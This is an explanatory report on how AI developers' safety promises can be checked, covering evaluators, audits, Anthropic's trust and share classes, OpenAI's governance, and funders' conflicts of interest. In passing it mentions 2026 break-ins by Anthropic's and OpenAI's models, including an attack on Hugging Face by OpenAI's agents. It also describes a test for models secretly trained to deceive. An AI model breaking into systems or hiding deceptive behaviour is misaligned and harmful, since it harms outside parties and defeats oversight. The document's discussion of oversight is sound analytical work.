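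Outside tests can detect a model's dangerous abilities, but they reveal little about how the company behaves. A tester who spends two weeks with a finished model doesn't learn whether the company paused training when it should have, or whether it overruled its safety staff. Evaluators paid by developers may also have reasons to be lenient.

A compliance audit provides a partial check. About once a year, Anthropic pays an outside firm to assess whether it followed the main procedures in its safety policy. The auditor can confirm that the company wrote a Risk Report on time and sent it to the board. But the review excludes "substantive outcomes", so the auditor doesn't have to judge whether the report was right. Procedural checks can still find important problems. When Anthropic reviewed its own compliance in 2024, it found that some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's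 full abilities. This is more serious than missing a deadline by three days, because such tests can make a dangerous model look safe.

The embedded evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 would see the most, because they would work inside the companies. Evaluators like these could have checked OpenAI's 20 per cent pledge in an afternoon by looking at how it allocated its chips. They could also see whether a training run stopped on the day the company said it did.

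It is still unclear whether any evaluators have started work at either company. In his November essay, Amodei proposed a law requiring evaluators, risk assessments before training, and independent tests. Regulators could then block a release, or even training, if they found the risk unacceptable. His support for a law is encouraging, because a company that admits evaluators voluntarily can also remove them. But a law could take years, and both companies could publish the terms of their existing promises now. The most important terms are who chooses the evaluators and whether they can publish without the company's approval. If Anthropic picks them and can veto what they write, they will mostly be well-informed advisers to the company rather than an independent check on it.

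One advantage of whistleblowers is that the company doesn't choose them. Much of what outsiders know about OpenAI's compute pledge comes from people who had worked on the team promised the compute or knew it well. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously, promises to protect them from retaliation, and has ruled out agreements that would stop former employees from raising safety concerns. It also shares the full Risk Reports with its regular staff, so hundreds of people could notice if the public version was misleading. But the company can rewrite the policy that contains these protections, and employees with valuable shares have a reason to stay quiet.

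Laws can carry penalties that voluntary promises lack. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require frontier developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. California can fine a developer up to $1 million per violation, a small sum for a company worth more than $1 trillion, though the publicity might hurt the company more. Illinois goes further and will require audits from 2028.

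The value of a legal audit depends on the standard the auditor applies. If the law only requires a developer to follow its own framework, the developer can write an easy one. Anthropic keeps a separate "Frontier Compliance Framework" to meet its legal duties. According to thezvi, the critic Nathan Calvin calls it weaker than the main policy and says it has no binding rules on how the company uses models internally. An auditor who checked only compliance with that document might find no violations even if the company was ignoring its more ambitious promises. Anthropic issued four versions of its policy between February and May 2026, so the version auditors examine in 2028 may have little in common with the one donors and employees rely on now.

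### What a funder can check at a company of ten people

A small shareholder in Anthropic has few ways to check its promises that aren't open to everyone else. They can read the Risk Reports and financial filings and test the public version of Claude, but they can't inspect a model in training, ask how many chips the alignment team has, or outvote the founders. The stock market listing has made false statements riskier for the company, because shareholders can sue if it misleads them about something important. But US rules generally stop a listed company from giving important information to some investors before others unless the recipients agree to keep it secret, so a friendly shareholder may learn less than before the listing.

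A funder of a ten-person safety company can get much closer, provided the agreement gives it access to the company's records. Suppose the company has promised to spend half its computing budget on a free test for deceptive models. Its cloud bill for March is $40,000, of which $12,000 is for the free test:

$12,000 ÷ $40,000 = 30 per cent.

The funder can ask about the gap in April and hold back the next instalment if the answer is poor. The promise is the same kind OpenAI made in 2023, but one person with an invoice can check it. The founders could label other work as part of the free test, so the funder should also look at the code and ask the engineers what they did that month.

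The funder can also check whether the product works, which most compliance audits don't cover. It could pay an independent researcher to prepare 20 small models, ten of them secretly trained to deceive, and ask the company to find those ten. If the company finds nine and wrongly flags one other model, that is much stronger evidence than a report, whereas five right and five wrong is no better than guessing. A bad result would be a clear warning, though a good one wouldn't guarantee that the product works on the most capable models.

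Whistleblowing works less well in a small company. When only ten people work there, the founders can probably guess who made an anonymous complaint, and that person may lose their job. The funder can reduce this problem by talking privately to every employee twice a year, whether or not anything seems wrong. The founders then have no reason to suspect anyone just for speaking to the funder.

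## Which company structures protect a safety mission, and who can undo them?

A company can rewrite its own safety policy, so donors also look for protection in something harder to change, usually the charter, which is the founding document a company files with the state. The charter determines who elects the directors, and the directors can overrule or dismiss the chief executive. Anthropic and OpenAI both have unusual charters meant to stop shareholders' interests from overriding the mission. How well these charters work depends on who can restrain the company and who can take that power away.

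### What a public benefit corporation's directors must do

More than 40 US states allow some version of the public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a public purpose in its charter, but fewer than two dozen such companies have listed their shares, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic's massive IPO is a stress test for public benefit corporations*.

Anthropic's directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the company's stated purpose, which is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The law doesn't specify how much weight each should get. Suppose a new model would earn $2 billion a month, and the safety team wants two more months of tests. The directors can delay the release and give up $4 billion, or release it now because they think the remaining danger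 is small. Delaware law, which governs Anthropic as well as OpenAI's business, protects either decision if the directors are well informed, have no conflict of interest and don't choose something that no sensible person would approve.

A public benefit corporation's directors may put its mission ahead of profit, but they don't have to. *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) gives an example from Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley. When Elon Musk offered far more for Twitter in 2022 than advisers thought it was worth, its directors had to sell, even if they thought he was the wrong person to run it. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered that concern, but they could also have decided to accept the offer because the price was so high.

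Only shareholders can sue over the balance. In a listed Delaware company, they must together own 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. For Anthropic at its listing price of $83, that is

$2,000,000 ÷ $83 ≈ 24,100 shares.

A safety-minded donor could buy enough shares to gain the right to sue over how directors balance profit against the company's mission, but would probably lose unless the directors had been careless or had a conflict of interest. People harmed by an AI system and donors who gave grants can't sue over that balance unless they own enough shares. Most investors who could sue have more to gain from profits than from caution.

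Delaware also requires a report to shareholders on the public benefit, but only every two years, and the company can keep it private. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026) exceeds these requirements because it is public, will appear annually and ends with comments from the Long-Term Benefit Trust. However, Anthropic assesses itself against five goals it chose, which include human flourishing and global stability as well as AI safety. A company with such broad goals can nearly always point to progress on one of them.

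By default, a public benefit corporation's directors can turn it back into an ordinary company if shareholders with a majority of the votes approve, so the legal form lasts only as long as the people who control the board and the votes want to keep it.

### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic calls its structure "novel" in its October 2026 prospectus. The company divides its shares into five classes, which separates the right to profits from the right to vote.

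| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, founders | One per share on general matters | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | On a few special matters | No |
| F | A company owned by the seven founders, which has the only share | 50.1 per cent of the total on general matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Google and Amazon | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
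| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has the only share | To elect and remove a majority of the directors | No |

The founders decide by majority how to cast their Class F vote, so any four of the seven can control it, as Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* points out. If they can't agree, the share's votes are split in the same proportions as everyone else's, according to The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026). A deadlock is unlikely with seven founders, but it could happen if one leaves and the rest split three to three.

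Class A shareholders together have the other 49.9 per cent of the votes, but some of these belong to the founders. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* lists each founder's holdings, which add up to about 1.7 billion Class A shares, including some options. Public investors therefore have well under 49.9 per cent.

The founders' Class F share was a late addition. The Legal 500 compared the seven drafts of the prospectus and found that the first had no such share and left control with the trust.

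The trust can't choose its majority entirely on its own either. According to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, the trust elects three of the seven directors by itself, and ordinary shareholders, among whom the founders have a majority, elect three more. The trust nominates the seventh, but can't appoint or remove that person without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. Mowshowitz, in thezvi, also calls one of the trust's seats "trickier" than the others.

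Stock exchange rules normally require independent directors to handle nominations. According to a Reuters report in The Standard, Anthropic is exempt because the trust's power over the board makes it a "controlled company", and it used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the nominating committee. This helped give Amodei, a founder, a say over the trust's fourth director.

### Who picks the trustees, and who can abolish the trust

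The trustees choose their own successors, serve one-year terms and hold no shares in Anthropic. Anthropic (2026) announced in July that the trust had appointed Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who works in global health, chairs the trust, and its other members include the national security expert Richard Fontaine and the physicist Christopher Stubbs, who joined in October, according to CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body*.

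The four are experienced and independent, but none is known mainly for work on AI safety. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a body for good governance in general. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano was one of the first trustees but left in 2024.

Abolishing the trust takes approval from all seven founders and a majority vote of the voting shareholders, according to NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026). NPR doesn't explain how each share class counts in that vote. If it worked like a general vote, the founders' 50.1 per cent would be enough for a majority. But Mowshowitz and Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor whom NPR interviewed, both describe the founders and employees as acting together, which suggests that the employees' Class E shares matter in this vote.

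Requiring all seven founders is a real obstacle, because any one of them can save the trust. If each had an 80 per cent chance of agreeing to abolish it, and they decided independently, the chance that all seven would agree is

0.8⁷ ≈ 21 per cent.

In practice the chance would be higher, since the founders have worked together for years and would try to persuade one another.

Outsiders couldn't examine these terms until recently. In early October 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) found nothing in the charter that let other shareholders override the trust. Converting the trust's share into an ordinary one required the trust's own consent. But loops suspected that the private trust agreement contained another way to dissolve the trust, and NPR's account suggests this was right. Four days before the public filing, *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt*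 (Bilanz, 2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still called the trust opaque. Anthropic then published the trust and founder agreements as exhibits, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026).

### When the founders leave

The founders' control has no expiry date, but it ends once most of them have gone, and the employees' Class E shares expire at the same time. The board then divides into three groups of similar size, whose members serve three-year terms. Someone who bought most of the voting shares could replace only the ordinary directors whose terms were ending that year, and the trust would still elect the majority. Mowshowitz therefore expects the trust to run Anthropic eventually, but thinks the founders will stay in charge through the years that matter most for AI.

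Anthropic has also planned for the trust's share falling into the wrong hands. According to The Standard, directors would still have to follow the public benefit provisions. These provisions offer weaker protection than the trust, because they only require directors to balance several interests.

### A disputed release

If the trustees wanted Anthropic to delay a model for two months and Dario Amodei, the chief executive, refused, they would have to persuade four of the seven directors. NDTV Profit notes that the trust can't dismiss him directly. Bilanz reports that the trust can block important decisions, but the powers described in the prospectus work through the board.

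If the three directors the trust elects alone support a delay and the three chosen by ordinary shareholders oppose it, the seventh director decides. A 4–3 vote for delay binds Amodei, and the board can dismiss him if he ignores it. If one of the trust's three directors sides with him, the trust can replace that director. But if the seventh director sides with him, the trust needs the nominating committee's consent to remove that person, and the founders can probably refuse, in which case the delay is voted down 4–3.

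Even the directors the trust elects owe their duties to the company rather than the trust, and they may honestly conclude that the model is safe enough. The trustees also need to hear about the dispute in time to act. Ten days before the release may be too late to find and appoint a new director.

If the trust wins the vote, the founders can try to abolish it. Tallarita described a nearly identical dispute to NPR and thought the founders and employees might "basically ally against the trustee". But a vote to abolish the trust would take time, and a public fight over safety could embarrass the company more than a two-month delay would.

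The trust was weaker for part of 2026. One of the directors it had elected resigned in May, and it hadn't filled the seat by early October. That left it with three of the six sitting directors, and the rules at the time let the chief executive break a tie. In a dispute like this one, Amodei would have won even if all three had voted against him.

### The removal and return of Sam Altman

OpenAI's structure was tested in 2023, when the nonprofit's board still controlled the for-profit arm. Investors had no right to elect directors, and the company capped their profits. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond the caps would go to the nonprofit.

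On 17 November 2023, four of OpenAI's six directors removed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been consistently candid with them but giving little further explanation. They had the legal right to remove him. Microsoft, which had invested billions and supplied OpenAI's computing power but had no vote on the board, offered jobs to Altman and any staff who wanted to follow him. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave unless the board reinstated him and resigned. Many of them also had money at stake in a sale of employees' shares that OpenAI had been arranging at a valuation of about $86 billion.

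Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board. The directors could have insisted on their legal rights, but they might then have controlled a company with almost no staff. The episode is limited evidence about whether a board can enforce safety, because the directors didn't present the dismissal as a dispute about a dangerous model. They might have succeeded if they had explained their decision more clearly and had a successor the staff trusted.

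### What the OpenAI Foundation can do now

In late 2024 OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control. It dropped that part of the plan in May 2025, after talks with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who oversee charities in those states. In October 2025 the for-profit arm became a public benefit corporation with ordinary shares and no profit caps. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the company, plus a right to more shares if the share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. Microsoft held about 27 per cent.

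The Foundation appoints all of the company's directors and can remove them. Its safety committee can require safeguards and stop the release of a model. Under the conditions the attorneys general obtained, the company's directors must consider only the mission when deciding safety and security questions. On paper, this arrangement is stricter than Anthropic's, in which directors balance the mission against profit and the trust elects only a majority of the board.

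After OpenAI's restructuring, nearly the same people sat on the boards of the company and the Foundation, which weakens the Foundation's oversight. A director who approves a release for the company is unlikely to reverse that decision for the Foundation. The Foundation also gains when the company's shares rise, whereas Anthropic's trustees own no shares in Anthropic.

State officials could bargain on the public's behalf over what happened to the OpenAI nonprofit's assets because those assets belonged to a charity. No attorney general has the same responsibility for Anthropic's mission, since Anthropic has always been a business.

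Private lawsuits have been a slower safeguard. Musk sued over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit origins, and in March 2025 a federal judge refused to block the conversion while the lawsuit continued. By the time a jury heard the case in 2026, OpenAI had finished restructuring.

### Power without votes

The events of 2023 support a broader argument that formal rules don't capture the power of people who can withhold something the company needs. Investors can refuse to fund the next round, employees can leave, and cloud suppliers control the chips, so any of these groups can make a decision very damaging to the company without having a vote on it.

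NPR estimates that Anthropic's employees together hold $232 billion in shares, an average of about $44 million for each of 5,300 people. If a delayed release lowered the share price by 10 per cent, they would lose $23 billion on paper. Many joined because they care about safety and might accept the loss, but a trustee can't count on that. Class E shares give extra weight to employees who have pledged shares to charity, and anyone who joins a competitor loses theirs. This favours committed staff over those who are only there for the money, but it may also favour people loyal to the founders.

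Google and Amazon hold Class N shares without general voting rights, and Amazon has agreed to limit its stake to 12 per cent. But they also sell Anthropic computing power and fund it on terms tied to its growth. According to Rijo, Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets. A long delay could cause Anthropic to miss a target and lose money it had planned to spend, even if nobody at Google objected to the delay.

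Anthropic is less exposed to this pressure than OpenAI was in 2023. It has several large suppliers, and it had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments in June 2026, before it raised another $107 billion through its listing and a private share sale. It could survive losing one partner's funding, though replacing that partner's chips might take much longer than replacing the money.

Charitable shareholders may limit managers' power less than donors expect. Rijo reports that two charities have given Dario Amodei irrevocable authority to vote their shares. Anthropic's planned Public Benefit Fund will hold non-voting shares. Donating shares can therefore leave the company's managers with more control.

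### Promises about profits

A windfall clause is a promise by an AI company to give away a large part of its profits if they become enormous. Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute proposed it in 2020. They worried that one company might capture much of the world's income, and thought companies would agree to the clause more easily before anyone knew which of them would make those profits.

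For example, a company might promise 20 per cent of any annual profit above 1 per cent of world output. If world output is $110 trillion, the threshold is $1.1 trillion. A company that earned $1.5 trillion would owe

0.2 × ($1.5 trillion − $1.1 trillion) = $80 billion.

The company would owe nothing in an ordinary year, so the promise costs little to make. OpenAI's profit caps had a similar purpose, and their removal shows that a company can drop such a promise before paying anything.

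A windfall clause doesn't make any model safer, because a company could release a dangerous system and still share its windfall as promised. The clause might make managers more comfortable about racing, since they could believe that everyone will benefit if they win. It might also reduce the incentive to race by making winning less profitable, but a company that keeps 80 per cent of its windfall still has a strong incentive to race.

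### Is Anthropic's trust strong enough?

Anthropic argues that trustees with no financial stake are better placed to consider harms to everyone else. Ordinary shareholders may want a quick release, and a board they elected would have to listen to them. If the trust chooses most of the board, the board can support managers who want to wait. Gadinis told NPR that agreement between the trust and the founders had helped Anthropic delay its Mythos model for several months, but he added that the company thought it was ahead at the time.

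There is also a reasonable argument for letting someone abolish the trust. Its members choose their own successors, so otherwise nobody could correct them if they became reckless or incompetent. Requiring every founder to agree makes it difficult to abolish the trust over one unpopular decision.

Critics object that the founders are among the people the trust is supposed to restrain. The founders can probably block the trust's choice of seventh director, and if enough employees join them, they can remove the trust. Mark Levine, the New York City comptroller, accepts that the public benefit form could help balance safety and growth, but complains that the founders' control leaves shareholders no way to hold the company to account.

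The trust's record gives the critics some support. It left a board seat empty for months, and there is no public case of it overruling management. The trust may be weak, or its members and the founders may have agreed so far. The Mythos delay doesn't settle this, because the founders wanted it too. At present the trust looks more useful for protecting cautious founders from investors than for stopping founders who are no longer cautious.

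### What an early donor can secure

A donor has the most bargaining power before large investors arrive. If a donor offers $2 million of a safety company's first $5 million round, founders who refuse the donor's terms would have to find 40 per cent of the round elsewhere. In a later round of $500 million, the same $2 million would be 0.4 per cent, too little to persuade anyone to redraft the charter. Famous founders with many offers can refuse even an early donor, but most safety companies aren't in that position.

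The donor should use this moment to change the charter rather than to ask for a personal seat on the board, which can end when one person leaves, as Open Philanthropy's did at OpenAI. The experience of both companies suggests several terms to ask for:

- An independent body must consent to any change in the mission or in its own powers.
- The body chooses its directors without the founders' approval and must fill an empty seat within, say, 60 days.
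- It has its own budget and can see safety information without asking the chief executive.
- Every agreement that could weaken or dissolve it is public.

These terms bind later investors, who buy their shares knowing about them, but the terms can still fail. If the company is three months from running out of cash, a large investor may offer to save it only if the independent body gives up its veto, and the body may reasonably prefer a weaker mission to a bankrupt company. A charter also can't stop the staff from leaving.

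The Legal 500 similarly advises founders to put their own control in the charter before selling shares to the public. Cloudflare's founders tried to add such control seven years after their company went public and are now defending it in a Delaware court.

A donor who buys Anthropic shares today can't negotiate any of this.

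## What conflicts arise when donors fund companies they also influence or oversee?

A donor with a board seat or a say in a company's charter can press the company to be careful. But the closer the donor is to the company, the less others can rely on what the donor says about it. A conflict of interest arises when someone has a duty to judge a matter fairly and a private reason to prefer one answer. It can exist even when everyone behaves well, because outsiders can't tell an honest favourable judgment from a biased one.

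Someone who works for a donor may have a private reason to favor an AI company, such as friends or relatives there, shares in it, or a seat on its board. Watchdogs also face a conflict if their budgets depend on the wealth of the company they watch.

### Friends and relatives

When Open Philanthropy announced its grant to OpenAI in 2017, it disclosed that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as its executive director, Holden Karnofsky. It also disclosed that Karnofsky was engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela.

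These ties were directly relevant to the grant because Open Philanthropy had relied largely on its technical advisers in choosing OpenAI. It also let OpenAI's staff review the announcement before publication and expected "informal relationships" between the two staffs to help the partnership. That expectation was reasonable, since people who trust each other talk more frankly. But Karnofsky would have found it awkward to conclude that OpenAI, his housemates' employer, was making the world more dangerous.

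In 2017 the field was so small that almost anyone qualified to judge OpenAI knew people there. Open Philanthropy could still have let someone outside that household make the final decision, but the announcement doesn't mention doing so.

All four people later held important positions in the industry or its oversight.

| Person | Position in 2017 | Later positions |
|---|---|---|
| Dario Amodei | OpenAI researcher and adviser to Open Philanthropy | Chief executive of Anthropic |
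| Daniela Amodei | Engaged to Karnofsky | President of Anthropic |
| Paul Christiano | OpenAI researcher and adviser to Open Philanthropy | Head of the research centre where METR began, Anthropic trustee, then head of AI safety at a US government institute |
| Holden Karnofsky | Executive director of Open Philanthropy | OpenAI director, then Anthropic employee |

Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy's staff in 2024. In *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace*, he explained that Open Philanthropy would benefit from "less ambiguity about my role in its funding decisions", especially as he was married to the president of a major AI company. However, he stayed on Open Philanthropy's board. He joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its safety policy, and the company didn't announce the hire (Mathews and Goldman, 2025, *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband*).

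Some people have moved from funders to AI companies. Joe Carlsmith explains in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he left Open Philanthropy, where he had worked full-time since 2019, to help design the character of Anthropic's model Claude. Companies understandably want to hire people who have spent years thinking about AI risk, but a grantmaker who might later want a job at Anthropic has a reason not to offend it.

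### Shares in a company whose critics you fund

Dustin Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, while his foundation, Good Ventures, was paying for much of the field's safety research and policy work. He therefore stood to profit from a company that some of his grantees criticised. Good Ventures also supports Horizon fellows, who advise congressional offices and federal agencies on technology. Their advice can lead to rules that raise or lower Anthropic's value.

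In early 2025, Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic shares into a nonprofit vehicle whose name they haven't disclosed. Tuna told Forbes India that they wanted to put any large return back into philanthropy and "dispel any perception of conflict of interest". Neither the couple nor their foundation owns shares in OpenAI.

The size of the stake is uncertain. Forbes estimated it at $500 million in November 2025 and later at no more than 0.8 per cent of the company, according to Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted*. At Anthropic's valuation of $965 billion in May 2026, the upper limit would be

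0.008 × $965 billion ≈ $7.7 billion.

The transfer removes the couple's personal gain. Moskovitz says the shares are now "entirely in our foundation". If it is legally a private foundation, the couple can't buy the shares back, even at a fair price.

The transfer doesn't stop the charitable budget from rising and falling with Anthropic's share price. Suppose the stake is worth $7 billion and a strict new law would cut Anthropic's value by 10 per cent. The couple's causes would lose $700 million, roughly what the two gave away in the whole of fiscal 2025. Now suppose their grantmakers are considering $1 million for a campaign to pause AI development. If the campaign has a 1 per cent chance of success and a pause would halve the share price, the expected loss is

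0.01 × 0.5 × $7 billion = $35 million.

A funder who thinks a pause would prevent a catastrophe should accept that loss, because the money is meant to prevent catastrophes. But the same grantmakers also have to estimate how much good a pause would do, and any estimate is so uncertain that nobody could detect a small bias towards protecting their budget.

Jaan Tallinn has a similar conflict, but he still owns his Anthropic shares and is one of the company's largest shareholders. He helps fund METR through grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF). METR tests Anthropic's models and also advises the European Union's AI Office, one of the company's regulators, under contract.

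### A director with two jobs

Luke Muehlhauser worked on AI policy at Open Philanthropy while he sat on Anthropic's board. A director's legal duties are to the company, no matter who proposed him for the seat. A director in this position might learn at a board meeting that the company will oppose a bill his grantees are campaigning for. He can't warn them without breaking the company's confidence, but if he says nothing, they may waste their money. If he quietly changes his grant decisions because of what he knows, he is using the company's confidential information against it.

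Muehlhauser left Anthropic's board in 2024 to focus on his work at Open Philanthropy, according to the company's *Jay Kreps appointed to Board of Directors*. He said the seat conflicted with Open Philanthropy's policy advocacy. He probably gave up little, because the right to fill his seat was due to pass to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust within months, but some observers thought the seat was the more important role. They said that Anthropic already supported most of the policy work Open Philanthropy funded, and that someone else with similar views could have taken his place.

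A donor can avoid most of this problem by nominating a director who shares its concerns but doesn't work for it or decide its grants. The donor then loses an informal source of information about the board, but a director who respects the duty of confidentiality couldn't have passed on much.

### Do grantees go easy on the companies?

Some critics say that Open Philanthropy's grantees avoid criticising AI companies, especially Anthropic, for fear of losing their funding. Muehlhauser denied this in a November 2024 post in *lukeprog's Quick takes* (lukeprog, 2024). He wrote that the leading companies were creating enormous risks with inadequate precautions and that people should criticise their reckless behaviour. He said that several grantees regularly did so in official statements and that some were proposing laws that nearly all the companies seemed to oppose. He also thought such criticism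 was too rare.

Some readers doubted him, so he posted a list of 32 links to examples that a colleague had collected. Of these, 29 were to posts on X, many by researchers and policy analysts. The other three were to a sceptical essay on Anthropic's interpretability research, safety grades that several grantees had helped to give AI companies, and an open letter calling for AI company employees to be free to warn the public.

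A reader then asked whether one of the people listed, a journalist at Vox's Future Perfect, was a grantee. Muehlhauser withdrew two entries after a colleague checked and found that Open Philanthropy had never funded Future Perfect. The reader also questioned the listing of a researcher at the Alignment Research Center. The centre had received Open Philanthropy funding in 2022 but had also avoided it for a time because of conflicts of interest.

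The correction hardly matters, since 30 examples remain. They show that grantees can criticise AI companies in public, but not how often grantees keep quiet, because the colleague was looking for criticism. Muehlhauser himself called the list a "convenience sample". Posts on a personal account are also less risky for an organisation than a critical report under its own name.

The list is also old. Anthropic was worth $60 billion in January 2025 and 16 times as much by May 2026, so the funders' financial interest has grown considerably.

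A harder accusation to check is that Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, refuses to fund the companies' harshest critics. Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, has said Coefficient Giving won't fund her group "because they serve Anthropic's interests", according to Transformer. But the funder turns down the vast majority of the projects it comes across, so one refusal is weak evidence, and the reason could have been the group's views, methods or results.

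Comparing similar cases would provide better evidence. A researcher could collect everything that safety groups published in the month after the 2026 break-ins by Anthropic's and OpenAI's models became public, remove the companies' names, and have independent readers rate how harsh each piece was. The OpenAI accident was more serious, so we should expect some difference in the ratings. But if groups funded by Anthropic shareholders were much gentler on Anthropic than groups without such funding, that would support the critics.

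Funders could release data on the applications they reject. Outside reviewers could then rate the proposals for quality without knowing the decisions, and check whether funders rejected groups that favour a pause more often than equally good groups that don't. This would still miss researchers who never applied because they assumed they would be rejected.

The same funding could also make fair criticism of Anthropic's rivals look partisan. Coefficient Giving supports Redwood Research, which investigated the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). Redwood's $36 million grant doesn't make its findings wrong, but OpenAI's defenders can point out that Coefficient Giving's founding donors invested in Anthropic, OpenAI's main competitor.

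### When a company's staff pay its watchdogs

Anthropic requires outside reviewers to have no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky has acknowledged that this is difficult because many Anthropic employees belong to the same social circles as AI safety researchers and "could be a major source of donations" for the nonprofits that might review the company's work.

Suppose a watchdog spends $10 million a year and gets 60 per cent of it from Anthropic's staff. It publishes a harsh report, the share price falls by 20 per cent, and the donors cut their gifts in proportion. The watchdog loses

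0.6 × 0.2 × $10 million = $1.2 million

a year, even if every donor admires the report. If some of them resent it, the loss is larger.

Donors can also have this influence without making threats. Anthropic employees will tend to give to groups whose views they share, and people who think building frontier AI is wrong seldom work there. Groups that help the company make its models safer may therefore grow faster than groups that want it to stop building them. One critic has suggested checking within five years whether Anthropic's wealth supplies more than 40 per cent of the money for AI safety nonprofits, and whether groups that recommend binding limits have grown more slowly than the rest.

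Some Anthropic staff, though, joined because they were frightened of AI, and they may want strict reviewers, including for their own employer. So much money has been promised to charity that safety groups that refused all of it might have to leave important work undone.

METR has tightened its rules on donations from AI company employees. Its founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that it was open to them if the donors weren't senior decision-makers and supplied less than half its funding. METR now accepts no money from employees of frontier developers or at their direction, and says it has never taken money from the companies. It still raised $71 million in six months, according to Infobae's *Quién está detrás de METR* (2026). A well-known evaluator can evidently do without employees' money, but a small new group might find it much harder.

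METR's ban on gifts from AI company employees doesn't cover large shareholders such as Tallinn. METR also receives money from pooled funds, including Longview Philanthropy's, which Transformer expects to attract donations from Anthropic employees. Such a fund could pass an employee's donation to METR without the employee asking, unless it kept AI company employees' money separate.

In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass made a broader accusation in a post on X that drew nearly five million views. He claimed that Moskovitz's Anthropic shares help to fund Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, which support METR, so that Anthropic's wealth pays for its own favourable reviews. Protos reported the claim without checking it. Coefficient Giving's chief executive, Alexander Berger, replied that the shares had not gone to his organisation. METR's incomplete list of supporters includes neither Good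 Ventures nor Coefficient Giving, so the direct link Bass described is unproven. METR's website does list support from SFF, and that support connects METR to another Anthropic shareholder.

METR's ties to Anthropic go beyond money. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that METR is not, partly because it has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a building with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people they were auditing would normally be considered to have a conflict of interest. He also thinks that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can take away whatever authority it has.

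Anthropic has since addressed part of this criticism through its terms with METR, whose evaluators began working inside the company in October 2026. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, six of them have company hardware, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors. They can publish without the company's approval, apart from limited redactions for matters such as customer data. But Protos reports that the agreement lasts eight weeks, so METR may soon need Anthropic's consent to continue.

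Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) requires evaluators to own no shares in the company and not to depend on it for money or operations. METR clearly meets the first part but less clearly the second, because AI companies give it large amounts of free model use, without which its research would be far more expensive. Anthropic is also working with the security nonprofit SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, which makes it less likely that one evaluator's friendships will determine the findings.

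### What the self-dealing rules cover

US tax law bans most transactions between a private foundation and its insiders. Insiders' spouses, ancestors and direct descendants also count as insiders, as does any company in which insiders together hold more than 35 per cent of the votes. Insiders can't sell property to the foundation, borrow from it or use its money for their own benefit, though it can pay them reasonable salaries for necessary work.

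A donor who sells AI shares to their own foundation owes a tax even if the price is fair. If they sell $10 million of shares at the market price, the tax is 10 per cent, or $1 million, for each year until they undo the sale. If they still refuse to undo it, the tax is 200 per cent, or $20 million. Giving the shares to the foundation is normally allowed.

The rules are strict about insiders who take a foundation's money, but they cover few of the conflicts in AI funding. For example, OpenAI was a charity in 2017, and the law doesn't count a fiancée's brother as family. A foundation can also hold Anthropic shares and fund Anthropic's evaluators as long as no insider profits. If a donor used a foundation's grants to raise the price of shares they personally owned, that could be illegal, but it would be very hard to prove if the grants also funded charitable work.

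### What each remedy fixes

Donors and watchdogs therefore have to deal with most conflicts themselves. The available remedies solve different problems.

| Remedy | What it fixes | What it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Outsiders know which judgements to check | The bias itself |
| Recusal | The conflicted person no longer decides | Colleagues may still want to please that person |
| Non-voting shares | The donor has no vote over the company | The donor still gains when the price rises |
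| Sale of the shares | The donor no longer gains from a higher price | Friendships, family ties and hopes of a job |
| Independent regranting | The donor can't reward or punish particular watchdogs | The total budget may still depend on the share price |
| Several funders | No single donor can close a watchdog down | Little protection if all the donors own the same shares |

Disclosure takes little effort, and several organisations already do it well. Transformer discloses that Coefficient Giving is its main funder, even in articles about Coefficient Giving. The research group Epoch AI lists paid work for Anthropic and xAI in *Support us*. Karnofsky has said he often opens meetings by mentioning his wife's position. But a listener who knows about the conflict still has to guess how much to discount what he says.

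Recusal works best when only one or two people have ties to the company. In 2017 Karnofsky could have recused himself, but Open Philanthropy would also have had to replace two of its technical advisers for that decision. When most of the experts in a field know one another, a funder may need to pay for an opinion from someone outside the field, who will know less about it but won't have friends with a stake in the decision.

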